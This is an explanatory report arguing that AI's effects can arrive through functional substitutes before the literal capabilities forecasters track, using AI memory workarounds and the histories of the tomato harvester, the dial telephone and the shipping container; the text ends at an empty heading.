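# Forecasting AI impact through functional substitutes rather than literal capabilities

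## Two ways to forecast AI: by what it can do and by what it causes

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) can give a date for an ability, such as the year in which a machine will write software as well as a professional programmer. It can also give a date for a consequence, such as the year in which most new software comes from machines. Even in simple arithmetic, the consequence can come before the ability or long after it. People often treat the two forecasts as one because they assume that the consequence has to wait for the ability and will follow soon after.

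A language model is a network of adjustable numbers that a developer trains on large amounts of text until it can answer questions or write code. For years such models were poor at long multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small models to multiply two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training the models got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a larger version did no better. The middle digits of the answer were the difficulty, because each depends on many pairs of digits from the two factors and on what the earlier columns carry over, and the models did not learn to keep track of these through ordinary training.

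A calculator doesn't have this problem, and a model can use one. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several leading models on adding pairs of random numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most of the models already made errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short program and reported the result. Its remaining mistakes came from not running a program or from miscopying the program's answer.

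Anyone who needed correct sums could therefore nearly always get them without waiting for a model that adds well. Models also soon gained the ability itself. Bai and colleagues got their small model to 100% with a different training method. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested what models can work out without writing down the steps. In those tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 33.2% of four-digit multiplications right and its later GPT-5.5 got 98.5%, though selection effects may have skewed both figures.

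### The parts of an AI system

In this report, a model is the trained network alone, and a system is the model with its tools, software and human helpers. Some glossaries define a system more narrowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that participants from 13 countries discussed in May 2026, defines it as one or more models plus components such as a user interface or a content filter, with no mention of people. The wider sense is more useful here because people often do the work that a model cannot.

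A tool is anything outside the model that the model can call on, such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs code. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scaffold with a calculator app that improves a system's mathematics. A system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and with little or no human oversight, is usually called an AI agent. A workflow with a human in the loop instead has people do or approve some of the steps.

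A capability is something a system reliably succeeds at when told to do it. It matters which system is meant, because Gemini with its code tool could add long numbers, while the model alone could not do so reliably. The model lacked the literal capability, which is the ability exactly as stated in a forecast or a rule, exercised by the model itself. The effect is the consequence in the world that makes a capability matter, in this case correct sums. A route is a particular combination of abilities, tools, people and surroundings that produces the effect. The code tool was a functional substitute, which is roughly an arrangement that produces an effect without the ability people usually think necessary for it.

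A milestone is a defined achievement whose date forecasters estimate. A risk threshold is a limit that obliges a developer or a government to act, for example by adding safeguards, once an AI system crosses it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such thresholds as early warnings or red lines, often based on measurable indicators such as model evaluations. One of its examples is a finding that a system can substantially assist malicious users in cyberattacks. A risk threshold defined by a level of ability, as in that example, is a capability threshold.

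### Artificial general intelligence and transformative AI

Forecasters discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) more than any other milestone, and most definitions of it are lists of abilities or summaries of such lists. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed definition. It defines AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this using ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score and is assessed with tests adapted from those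 psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The score measures cognition, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer it as a direct predictor of automation or of how AI will spread through the economy.

Holden Karnofsky instead defined advanced AI by its effects. Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted to compare AI with other causes it might fund. That comparison depended on how many people a development would affect and how deeply. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) therefore defines transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such an AI wouldn't need a humanlike mind. It could count as transformative "despite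 lacking many abilities humans have", for instance by speeding up a few important sciences while remaining limited everywhere else.

This difference affected forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. Karnofsky put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10% or more, partly because he saw many possible paths to it, not all of which required reproducing most of the functions of a human brain. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) makes a related criticism of older terms such as "human-level AI" and AGI, which imply that the systems to be concerned about are mainly those that are human-like or sufficiently general.

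In practice the two kinds of definition overlap, as Karnofsky's own essay shows. Because the first definition left so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a second, more concrete one, much of which is also about abilities. An AI qualifies if it can fulfil all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition, "unaided by humans". It also qualifies if it can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up the majority of full-time jobs in 2016. A third possibility, AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, has no such condition. Karnofsky included the word "unaided" to distinguish future systems from the software of the day, but also observed that scientists working with such systems might make faster progress than the systems alone, and that neither definition strictly implies the other. If mixed teams of scientists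 and machines brought about a new industrial revolution, the first definition would count it, but the second might not.

The definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter has caused similar confusion. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, groups this with definitions by capability in its short guide *AGI*. Its examples of definitions by effect are $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in the world economy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses the same charter sentence as an example of an economic family of definitions. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the sentence does not describe an AI system at all. They point out that whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments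 on people, which no laboratory test of the AI could settle.

Definitions by effect measure what society cares about. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* records the common complaint that economic value is not a cognitive property. This is a fair objection to using economic output to measure intelligence, but it does not apply to a forecast of what AI will do to jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the more serious objection that new technology spreads slowly and a definition by effect gives no way to anticipate where the spread will end. Developers can test a model's abilities in a laboratory as soon as it is finished, but its effects become visible only later, which may be too late for a safety rule. Forecasters and regulators understandably fall back on abilities even when they are worried about effects.

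Careful forecasters already know that an ability and its effects can arrive at different times. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it enters widely used products, and when society begins to change measurably. They note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In this scheme the effect follows the named capability, perhaps much later. The possibility of substitutes raises the question of whether the effect has to wait for that capability at all.

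### The argument from effects

The case for watching effects rather than literal capabilities runs as follows.

1. A forecast of impact is about effects. Someone who asks when AI will speed up medicine or help criminals break into computers wants to know about cures and break-ins, and cares about the abilities of a model only as a guide to these.
2. Many effects have more than one route. Correct sums can come from a model that adds well, from a model that writes a program, or from a model whose work a clerk checks.
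3. Many milestones and thresholds name only one route. Usually it is the route on which the model itself exercises the ability that a person would use for the job.
4. Such milestones and thresholds can therefore give the wrong date or sound the wrong alarm. If another route opens first, the effect arrives before the forecast date, and a rule that looks only at the model's own ability may not trigger. The error can also run the other way: the model acquires the named ability, and the effect still fails to appear because some other part of the route is missing.

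The argument shows only that the error can occur. How often it occurs and how large it is depend on how many effects can actually be produced in a second way that works well enough.

*Functional vs. Technical AGI* (Miessler, 2025) defines technical AGI as a system that can generalise what it knows to challenges it has never seen, and functional AGI as a system that can replace an average knowledge worker of 2022. If the replacement is 319 narrow models under some elaborate coordination, the worker has still lost the job. That conditional is hard to fault. But Miessler's list of what the worker does includes taking direction from managers and changing course when a project's scope changes, and it is not clear that a collection of narrow models could do these things without much of the generalising that the functional definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

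*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, starts from similar premises and argues that planners should ask which transformation AI will bring about first. For each candidate, they should ask which capabilities it needs and whether there are shorter paths to it. One reason the paper gives for expecting large changes before AGI is that technology has rarely advanced in big jumps, so systems somewhat short of AGI will probably be able to change a great deal.

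### The rival claim

People who hold the opposing view agree that impact is about effects, but they dispute how often a system can produce an effect without the ability it lacks. They think the missing ability is usually what blocks the effect, and that workarounds hide this. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which developers use a system's strengths to make up for its weaknesses, creating a brittle illusion of generality. For example, a search engine can supply facts that a model recalls unreliably, but it does not give the model a store of its own experience to learn from, and an observer who sees the right facts may not notice the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power however good the others are. They argue that a system could score 90% on their scale and still be severely handicapped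 if the missing tenth were long-term memory.

They explicitly warn that people who mistake contortions for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. The rival claim supports a conclusion about impact only if the work that matters most requires the missing abilities. That is plausible for many jobs. A workaround may work for a demonstration, or for the routine nine-tenths of a task, but fail on the remaining tenth, without which the rest has little value. In that case, a forecaster who tracks workarounds will expect the impact too early, and the literal ability will be the better guide.

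Both sides can use the same example. Language models are at best mediocre at chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, but a system that can download and run a chess engine will play better than any human. They add that the same system would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks and could not learn new skills from experience without further training. Substitutes work unusually well for chess and arithmetic because the tool already exists, calling it takes few resources, and the rules determine whether a result is correct. No comparable tool exists for negotiating a contract or running a hospital ward.

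The dispute is thus over how closely other effects resemble arithmetic, which is an empirical question. If the argument from effects is right, effects should regularly appear before the abilities thought necessary for them, at a quality and price that users accept. If the rival claim is right, workarounds should fall short, and the effect should appear only once the missing ability does. The following sections test both claims against the history of technology, AI agents up to late 2026, and the forecasts and safety rules that depend on the answer.

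## What counts as a functional substitute, tested on machine memory

Before anyone can count how often workarounds succeed, both sides have to agree on what success means. If a functional substitute is anything that gets by without the usual ability, almost every tool qualifies in some respect, and a sceptic can always name another respect in which it falls short. A stricter definition avoids the stalemate:

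> An arrangement X substitutes for a capability C, for a given effect E and setting, if a system with X in place of C still produces E within stated limits of quality, cost, speed and scale.

Suppose a telephone company runs its helpline with a language model that retains nothing between calls. Customers who call back expect answers consistent with what the company promised them last month, so the company keeps a file of earlier calls, and software gives the model the relevant entries when a customer calls. A claim worth testing would be that, at a company that records every call, the file substitutes for memory in keeping answers consistent with earlier promises. To meet the claim, the system would have to get 95% of these answers right, within two seconds, at a cost of a few cents a call, for a million customers.

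The claim is long, but removing any part makes it worse. Without the quality limit, a file that brought up the right entry half the time would count. Without the cost limit, so would a clerk who reread a customer's whole history before each call, and without the speed limit, the clerk could take days to call back. Without a scale, a file that works for fifty customers but fails at a million would count. The claim has to name the setting because the file is useless at a company whose shop staff make promises in person and write nothing down. Without the effect, the claim becomes "the file substitutes for memory", which is true of last month's promises but not of an experienced operator's sense of which complaints lead customers to leave. Without the capability, the claim is only that files are useful, which doesn't correct any forecast.

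The limits should come from the forecast being examined, because anyone free to choose them can make any substitute succeed or fail. A prediction that models will take over helplines because they are cheaper than operators already includes a cost limit, which is an operator's wage, and a prediction about a whole industry already includes a scale.

### Elicitation, acquisition, appearance and a need that goes away

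Elicitation is one of several things that can look like substitution. It means getting a model to show an ability it already has, for instance by rewording a question or adding a worked example, so nothing replaces that ability. The same setup can involve both. When Gemini added long numbers by running a program, the program substituted for the model's own adding, but an instruction to use the program for every long sum would only elicit the model's skill at writing code.

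A model can also acquire the capability itself, as a small network did when researchers found a training method that taught it to multiply. The model is then no longer using a substitute, and it may also gain whatever else depends on that capability.

A program may imitate a capability without producing its effect. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words, and gave a stock reply about fathers to any sentence containing "father". When it found no key word, it returned to an earlier remark or used a stock phrase. Even Weizenbaum's secretary sent him out of the room so she could use it in private. During a short conversation the program may well have substituted for a listener, but it would be rash to infer that it substituted for a psychiatrist in helping anyone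 recover.

Finally, the need for the capability can disappear. If the telephone company stops making individual promises and charges everyone the same published price, its helpline no longer needs to remember what each caller was promised. The effect again arrives without the ability, so a forecast based on when the ability will arrive is again wrong. Unlike a file of calls, which can break or fill up with errors, this substitute fails only if the company starts making individual promises again.

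### Block's lookup table

After describing Weizenbaum's program, Block imagined a much larger imitation to challenge the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible answers to whatever anyone types. The machine's programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's contributions make sense. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the questioner replies, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and it continues this way until the hour is up. Every answer is sensible, but Block judged that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

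Block writes that the whole point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence". It would be a perfect substitute if producing the effect were enough, but it is too large to build. Block borrows an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes quite arbitrarily that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences an hour. A one-hour machine would then have to store (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Each further sentence multiplies the list by another 10¹⁵, so a two-hour machine would need 10³⁰⁰⁰ entries. Block also describes a smaller version, in which the programmers write only one reply to each thing the questioner might type. Only the questioner's fifty sentences then multiply the number of entries. On the same assumptions, a one-hour machine would need 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, which is still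 too many for anyone to build.

The table's size doesn't matter to Block, who needs only a logically possible machine to refute a claim about what intelligence is, but it is decisive for a forecast. A lookup table can substitute for conversation within a cost limit only if the conversation is very short or very predictable, as in a telephone menu. Block suggests that a machine that only had to match ordinary people, who get bored and misread things, might manage with a smaller table and some of Weizenbaum's tricks. Lowering the quality limit this way would make the table cheaper, but it would still grow with every sentence added to the conversation.

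The table also has a limited range, so a machine whose programmers finished last year cannot discuss this morning's news. Block replies that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. That is a fair answer in a debate about intelligence, but a newspaper still could not use the machine to cover current events. A later reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. If so, a long and varied enough trial should expose this kind of substitute without anyone inspecting its inner workings.

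Block also gives a simpler example. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and looks like a genius because he copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. But both boards show the same game, so whatever Jones loses on one he wins on the other, and his total is always one point out of two. The trick substitutes for chess skill if the goal is to impress people for an evening, but it cannot win a tournament.

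### Otto's notebook

A notebook is a harder case because it costs almost nothing. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, so a mind can extend beyond the head.

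Otto's notebook qualifies as memory because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can find the information without difficulty, automatically accepts what he reads, and accepted it once before, when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers are least sure of the last condition. The list works quite well as a specification for a memory substitute, but any system that automatically accepts its notes will repeat the errors in them. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake and now walks to the wrong place.

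Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, answer with a joke about a pencil that can think because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that being coupled to something is different from being part of it. Nerve cells that lead to a muscle are coupled to the muscle without being part of it, and Otto's constant use of the notebook does not make the notebook part of his memory. Whether the notebook is part of his memory would depend on what kind of process goes on in it. Adams and Aizawa think the evidence shows that brains process information on principles of their own, including psychological laws of how people form and recall memories. Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind.

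A forecaster does not need to settle that dispute, since Otto reaches the museum whichever side is right. The objection is still useful because, if a notebook is not a memory, the fact that it can replace memory for one task is no reason to expect it to do so for others. Otto may find every address he wrote down and still fail to recognise a friend, or play a tune no better after a month of practice.

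Donald Norman, who introduced the term "cognitive artifact" for devices such as maps and multiplication tables, argued in 1991 that such a device appears to an outside observer to help a person do the same task better, but gives the user a different task. *Cognitive Artifacts* (Giardino, 2025) cites the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's example of a shopping list, which leaves the shopper's memory unchanged and helps by calling on other skills. The shopper has to write the list, take it along and look at it in the shop.

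Norman's distinction makes explicit that a substitute removes the need for one ability but creates a need for others, so it works only in a system that has them. For example, someone who keeps notes must choose what to write down before knowing what will matter later.

### The case against "capability contortions"

A language model holds information in its weights and its context window. The weights are numbers, set during training, that store what the model has learnt. In ordinary use, they don't change after the developer releases the model. The context window is the text the model can take into account at once, including whatever the user types. That text disappears when the session ends unless other software saves it.

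The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, with up to ten points for each domain, makes this gap very visible.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
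| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, while long-term storage stayed at zero. To test long-term storage, a system might be asked to repeat a grocery list from earlier, keep using the Oxford comma a week after a user requested it, or encrypt a message with a cipher it learned two days before. Testers must open a new session and switch off external tools, because otherwise they might be measuring the context window or a search engine. This is a sensible way to measure the literal capability, but it means the zero doesn't show how well the same model would do with a file of notes.

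Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that people who load an entire codebase into a long context window are using working memory to make up for missing storage. They say this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention mechanism, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database or the web and adds the passages it finds to the model's context. Their objection to this is the same as the one about search engines: the model gets facts but no growing store of its own experience.

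Most of these complaints concern limits on cost (expense), quality (overload) and scale (weeks of context). An aid can have all these limits and still work well on smaller jobs, and each may ease as prices fall and context windows grow. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for these limits without measuring them, since their memory tests never compare a system with notes to one without. The complaint about experience is more serious. If people want memory for the sake of learning, and retrieval only finds facts, then lower prices won't make retrieval produce the effect they want.

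Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about misjudged AGI dates follows from their definition, which does not count a longer context window as progress on storage. That reasoning does not apply to every consequence of AI. They also list strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that does all AI research without people and AI that makes human labour economically obsolete.

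Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, accepts much of this diagnosis but proposes separating good aids from bad ones by testing a system three times: with all its aids, with damaged aids, and with none. Damage might mean corrupting or deleting 30% of a database, or cutting the context window to a fifth of its length. If the score drops by less than 20 percentage points at each step, and the system keeps its pattern of strengths and most of what it has learnt, the aid compensates for a weakness. If the score falls by more than 30 points at the first step, or collapses at the second, the aid was a contortion. Reynolds illustrates this with two invented systems, one scoring 80%, 70% and 65% in the three tests and the other 80%, 45% and 20%.

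Otto would fail this test because he doesn't know where the museum is without his notebook, although he always arrives with it. Reynolds defends the standard by noting that people who lose a calculator become less efficient but can still function. That is a reasonable standard for an intelligent agent. For forecasting effects, the trial with damaged aids is more informative, because databases decay and notes go missing, whereas few firms would run a helpline after deleting its files. How much a system's performance drops without any aid matters mainly where someone might take the aid away.

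### Agents with notes, summaries and small updates

The zero in the table is for models from 2023 and 2025. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a survey of the problem from early 2026, describes much the same situation, with developers still freezing the weights on release. The main obstacle was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that adjusts its weights to new material tends to overwrite what it knew before. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large models. Claude, Anthropic's model, seemed to remember its users, but only because software saved information from their chats in a separate database that the model could consult like an attached file.

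So AI systems still lacked the ability at the start of 2026. That could have changed by the end of the year, because developers were working hard on the problem and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a satisfying solution within 2026.

By then, several models already had context windows of one to two million tokens (word fragments), and two million tokens is about 25 novels. Many jobs never produce that much relevant text. When a job does, an agent can compress the session into a summary and continue, but it must choose what to include, as the shopper does when writing a list. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), discusses a complaint by Patel, a podcaster, about the coding agent Claude Code. Patel and the agent would work out an improvement to a program together, but after he had it compress the session, it would often undo the improvement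 because the summary had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz proposed writing the reason into the code as a comment, as programmers do for one another, though he did not know whether this worked yet. The example shows that a summary can keep a fact but omit why it matters, though one user's experience with a 2025 tool cannot show how common the fault was or whether it persists.

Developers can also change the model slightly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones. Each set takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. Transformer compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. It suits small changes, but it couldn't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

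LoRA also shows where a substitute starts to become the capability itself. Transformer counts it among the workarounds, while Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a LoRA module which continually adjusted to new experience might be a form of real long-term memory. Both can be right, depending on who directs the learning. An engineer who trains the extra weights on a firm's documents decides what is worth learning and when, and so supplies a part of learning that the system lacks. A system that did this for itself repeatedly, without losing what it already knew, would have acquired the capability. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, sets roughly that standard, requiring the system to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add the result without overwriting the rest.

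Google had published two designs that move in this direction. Titans attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model, and the module changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens. Nested Learning divides a network into layers that update quickly and layers that update slowly, so that it can learn new material without displacing the old. HOPE, a model built on the second design, beat standard models on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the tests did not measure whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Liu thought HOPE probably just forgot a little less.

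Transformer observed that language models had taken over software engineering without being able to learn in the strict sense. If that is even roughly right, it is strong evidence that this ability was not necessary for a very large effect. Software may be an unusually favourable case, though. Programmers were already keeping a detailed record of their work in code, comments, tests and change histories long before agents arrived, and experienced programmers were available to remember what the record left out. Nurses and sales managers leave much thinner records of their work.

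### Finding a fact and getting better at a job

Notes and retrieval are a good substitute for remembering a past fact wherever somebody recorded the fact and the software can find it. Many of the examples in the memory tests of Hendrycks and colleagues are of this kind. A grocery list, an address, a user's new weight or the steps for cleaning a dataset all fit in a text file, and a model that scores zero on these examples unaided could probably pass most of them with such a file. Recognising a face or a voice after two days would need a different sort of file.

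Preferences are harder, because people often cannot put them into words. Patel describes writing an essay with a model, rejecting its first four paragraphs and rewriting them himself, after which its suggestions became good. The model had learned something real from the long context, but lost it when the session ended. Mowshowitz thinks that supplying a collection of earlier corrections at the start of each session would recover most of that learning. This is plausible for a writing style, which a few pages can show, though someone would still have to choose the pages.

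Patel's main argument is about skill. A child learns the saxophone by trying to play it, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student gets one attempt, and after a mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one. No student will play well from reading the instructions, however good they become. Patel thinks users of language models are in the teacher's position.

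Mowshowitz is not so sure. A model can take in far more instruction than a child, a user can restart the same "student" from the same state as often as necessary, and the model can use tools. Mowshowitz is confident of being able, with enough work, to write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. If so, the robot would be a functional substitute for a saxophonist, but the skill would be the programmer's, like the wit in Block's machine, and making the robot play the clarinet would take another project. Someone who learns by practice can move from one instrument to the next with much less work. Employers pay for workers who can learn because those workers can add many skills at low cost, which the robot can't do.

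Learning on the job may matter less than this suggests. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply to Patel appears in the same piece by Mowshowitz, thought that most useful tasks in 2025 were limited first by other problems, such as agents' general confusion on longer programming jobs. He also expected that further training on feedback could come to resemble how people learn at work. The models were worse than people at judging their own results and learned less from each example, but he considered these differences of degree.

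The available measures do not settle the matter, because they measure retention. For Reynolds's index of durable learning, testers teach a system something new, test it at once, and test it again after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without tools. They divide each later score by the first and average the results. A system that scores 80% at first and then 60%, 40% and 20% gets ratios of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and an index of 0.5. Repeating the test with the notes switched on would directly measure the substitute. But the index caps each ratio at 1, so a system that improved with practice would score the same as one that forgot nothing. Another of Reynolds's indices does track falling errors, over about five attempts at a single task. The memory domain of Hendrycks and colleagues covers associations, the gist of stories and exact recall.

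An employer choosing between an agent with notes and a person who will learn needs to know whether the agent does its fiftieth job of a given kind better than its first, when the details are new each time and nobody has rewritten its instructions in between.

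## Technology history: effects achieved without the skill they replaced

Agents that work from notes are too recent for anyone to know how they will compare with experienced workers over decades, but older machines have a longer record. Farmers, telephone companies, shipping lines and banks all found ways to get results without the human skill that had produced them, and economists and historians have since measured the effects.

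### The tomato harvester

In the early 1960s workers still picked California's canning tomatoes by hand and, according to UC Davis, which helped to replace them, "very gently". A picker had to tell ripe fruit from green and take it off the plant without bruising it. Most pickers were braceros, Mexican labourers whom growers hired for the season under a government programme. According to Runsten and LeVeen (1981), in *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture*, braceros made up 80 to 90% of the peak workforce in the programme's last years.

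No machine of the time could see and handle fruit as a picker did. In 1942 Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at UC Davis, set out to breed a tomato that would not need such care. The fruit had to be tough, come off the stem easily and ripen at the same time as the others on the plant. According to UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors*, the engineer Coby Lorenzen joined the work in 1949 to design the harvester. It cut the whole plant, shook off the tomatoes and carried them to a truck driving alongside. Since this destroyed the plant, each field gave only one harvest, and any fruit still green was lost.

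Growers had little reason to buy a tomato harvester while they could hire braceros. The bracero programme ended in 1964, and wages rose 26% within a year. According to Runsten and LeVeen, machines harvested 3.5% of the crop in 1964, 20% in 1965, 70% in 1966 and all of it by 1970. Harvesting a ton of tomatoes took 70% less labour in 1970 than in 1960.

The early results were poor by the old standard. The new tomatoes were still too soft and ripened too unevenly, and growers lost a good deal of fruit until after 1970. The average yield fell from 21 tons an acre in 1964 to 17 in 1967, then rose to nearly 24 in 1970. Weather may explain part of the fall. Growers accepted the losses because they expected hand labour to become scarce and expensive.

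The rest of the industry also had to change. Philip Martin, an agricultural economist writing for the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), which campaigns for less immigration, describes how canneries switched from taking tomatoes in 50-pound boxes to taking them in 12.5-ton truckloads. A grower might accept the rejection of a box worth $2 at current prices, but not of a truckload worth $1,000, so the state set up stations to judge each load's quality from random samples. Hundreds of growers with hundreds of acres each replaced the thousands who had farmed a few acres each.

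The harvester did not do everything a picker had done. People rode on the early machines and still sorted red fruit from green by eye, though faster and in one place. The harvester also did not work for tomatoes sold fresh. *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (Schmitz and Seckler, 1970) estimated that society earned a gross return of about 1,000% on the research, and noted that the displaced pickers had no union to demand compensation and received none. UC Davis, which is not a neutral party, maintains that new jobs in fields, trucks and canneries more than made up for the lost ones, but Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* treats the net effect on farm jobs as unknown.

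### The dial telephone

A telephone caller in 1910 lifted the receiver and told an operator whom they wanted to reach. The operator had to understand the request, find the right socket on a switchboard, plug in the wire, monitor the call and write a billing ticket. At busy times one operator might take 200 to 300 requests an hour. A machine doing the job the same way would have had to understand speech.

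Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a telephone switch in 1889 that connected calls without an operator. In a later version, the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses down the line to move switches at the exchange until they reached the right line. The exchange no longer needed a person to understand the caller's request, because callers looked up the number in a directory and entered it in a form the switches could use.

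AT&T, which ran most American telephones, installed its first dial sets in 1919. Dials were on 32% of its telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and its last manual exchange closed in 1978. AT&T began using speech recognition widely on operator calls only in the early 1990s, and that software recognized only a handful of set phrases. A forecaster in 1910 who expected automatic calls to wait for machines that understood speech would have been wrong by about seventy years.

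Someone who had seen Strowger's invention and expected operators to disappear within a decade would also have been badly wrong. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, examine why AT&T took so long to automate, even though it was rich and made its own equipment. In AT&T's trials in the early 1900s, automatic switches brought no real savings and served callers no better than operators did. Even once the switches worked well, AT&T had to find other ways to do the rest of the operators' work, such as helping lost callers, handling emergencies and timing calls for billing.

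Some obstacles to dial service were small and unexpected. Telephone numbers in large cities began with the name of an exchange, which callers could not enter on a dial with only digits. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so callers could dial the first letters of the name. It also had to teach the public to dial, using newspaper notices, film clips and demonstrations. Some customers resented doing the work themselves.

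The economic case for automatic switching was also stronger in large cities than in small towns. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible pairs of callers, so as a large city's network grew, each call passed through more operators and cost more. Automatic switching relieved that problem. Small towns hardly had it, because a few operators could handle all their calls cheaply, and many kept their operators for decades.

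Dialing replaced operators only for local calls at first. Callers still needed operators for long-distance connections, information and emergencies, and these jobs went to older and more experienced staff. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80% as soon as a city switched to dialing. Ten years later, women who had been operators at the time of the switch were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. The young women who came after them found work at the same rate as before, mostly as secretaries and typists or in restaurants. Correctly forecasting that machines would connect the calls would not have been enough to predict these effects.

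### The shipping container

Before the 1950s, most manufactured goods crossed the sea as loose crates, sacks and barrels. Dockers packed these into a ship's curved hold so that nothing crushed anything else or shifted in a storm, and the goods for the first port came out first. A robot docker would have needed good eyesight, deft hands and a sense of what was heavy or fragile.

Malcom McLean, who owned an American trucking company, made most of the skill of loading loose cargo unnecessary by putting goods in large metal boxes. A crane could lift every box the same way, and its operator did not need to know what was inside. In April 1956 McLean's ship *Ideal X* carried 58 boxes from Newark to Houston. The company estimated that loading them cost about 16 cents a ton, compared with nearly six dollars for loose cargo.

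Shipping containers saved little until ports had cranes for them and other firms used the same sizes. Regular container services across the Atlantic began in 1966, and an international standard for container dimensions followed in 1968. Containers took over the main routes between rich countries during the 1970s.

Shipping containers made stowing cargo much easier but did not eliminate the work. People still pack each container, but they do it in a warehouse or factory with no ship waiting at the quay. The container has straight walls, and the goods often come from a single sender. Planners must also decide where each container goes so that the ship stays balanced, and cargo too big for a container, such as a turbine, travels much as it did before.

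### The cash machine and the phone

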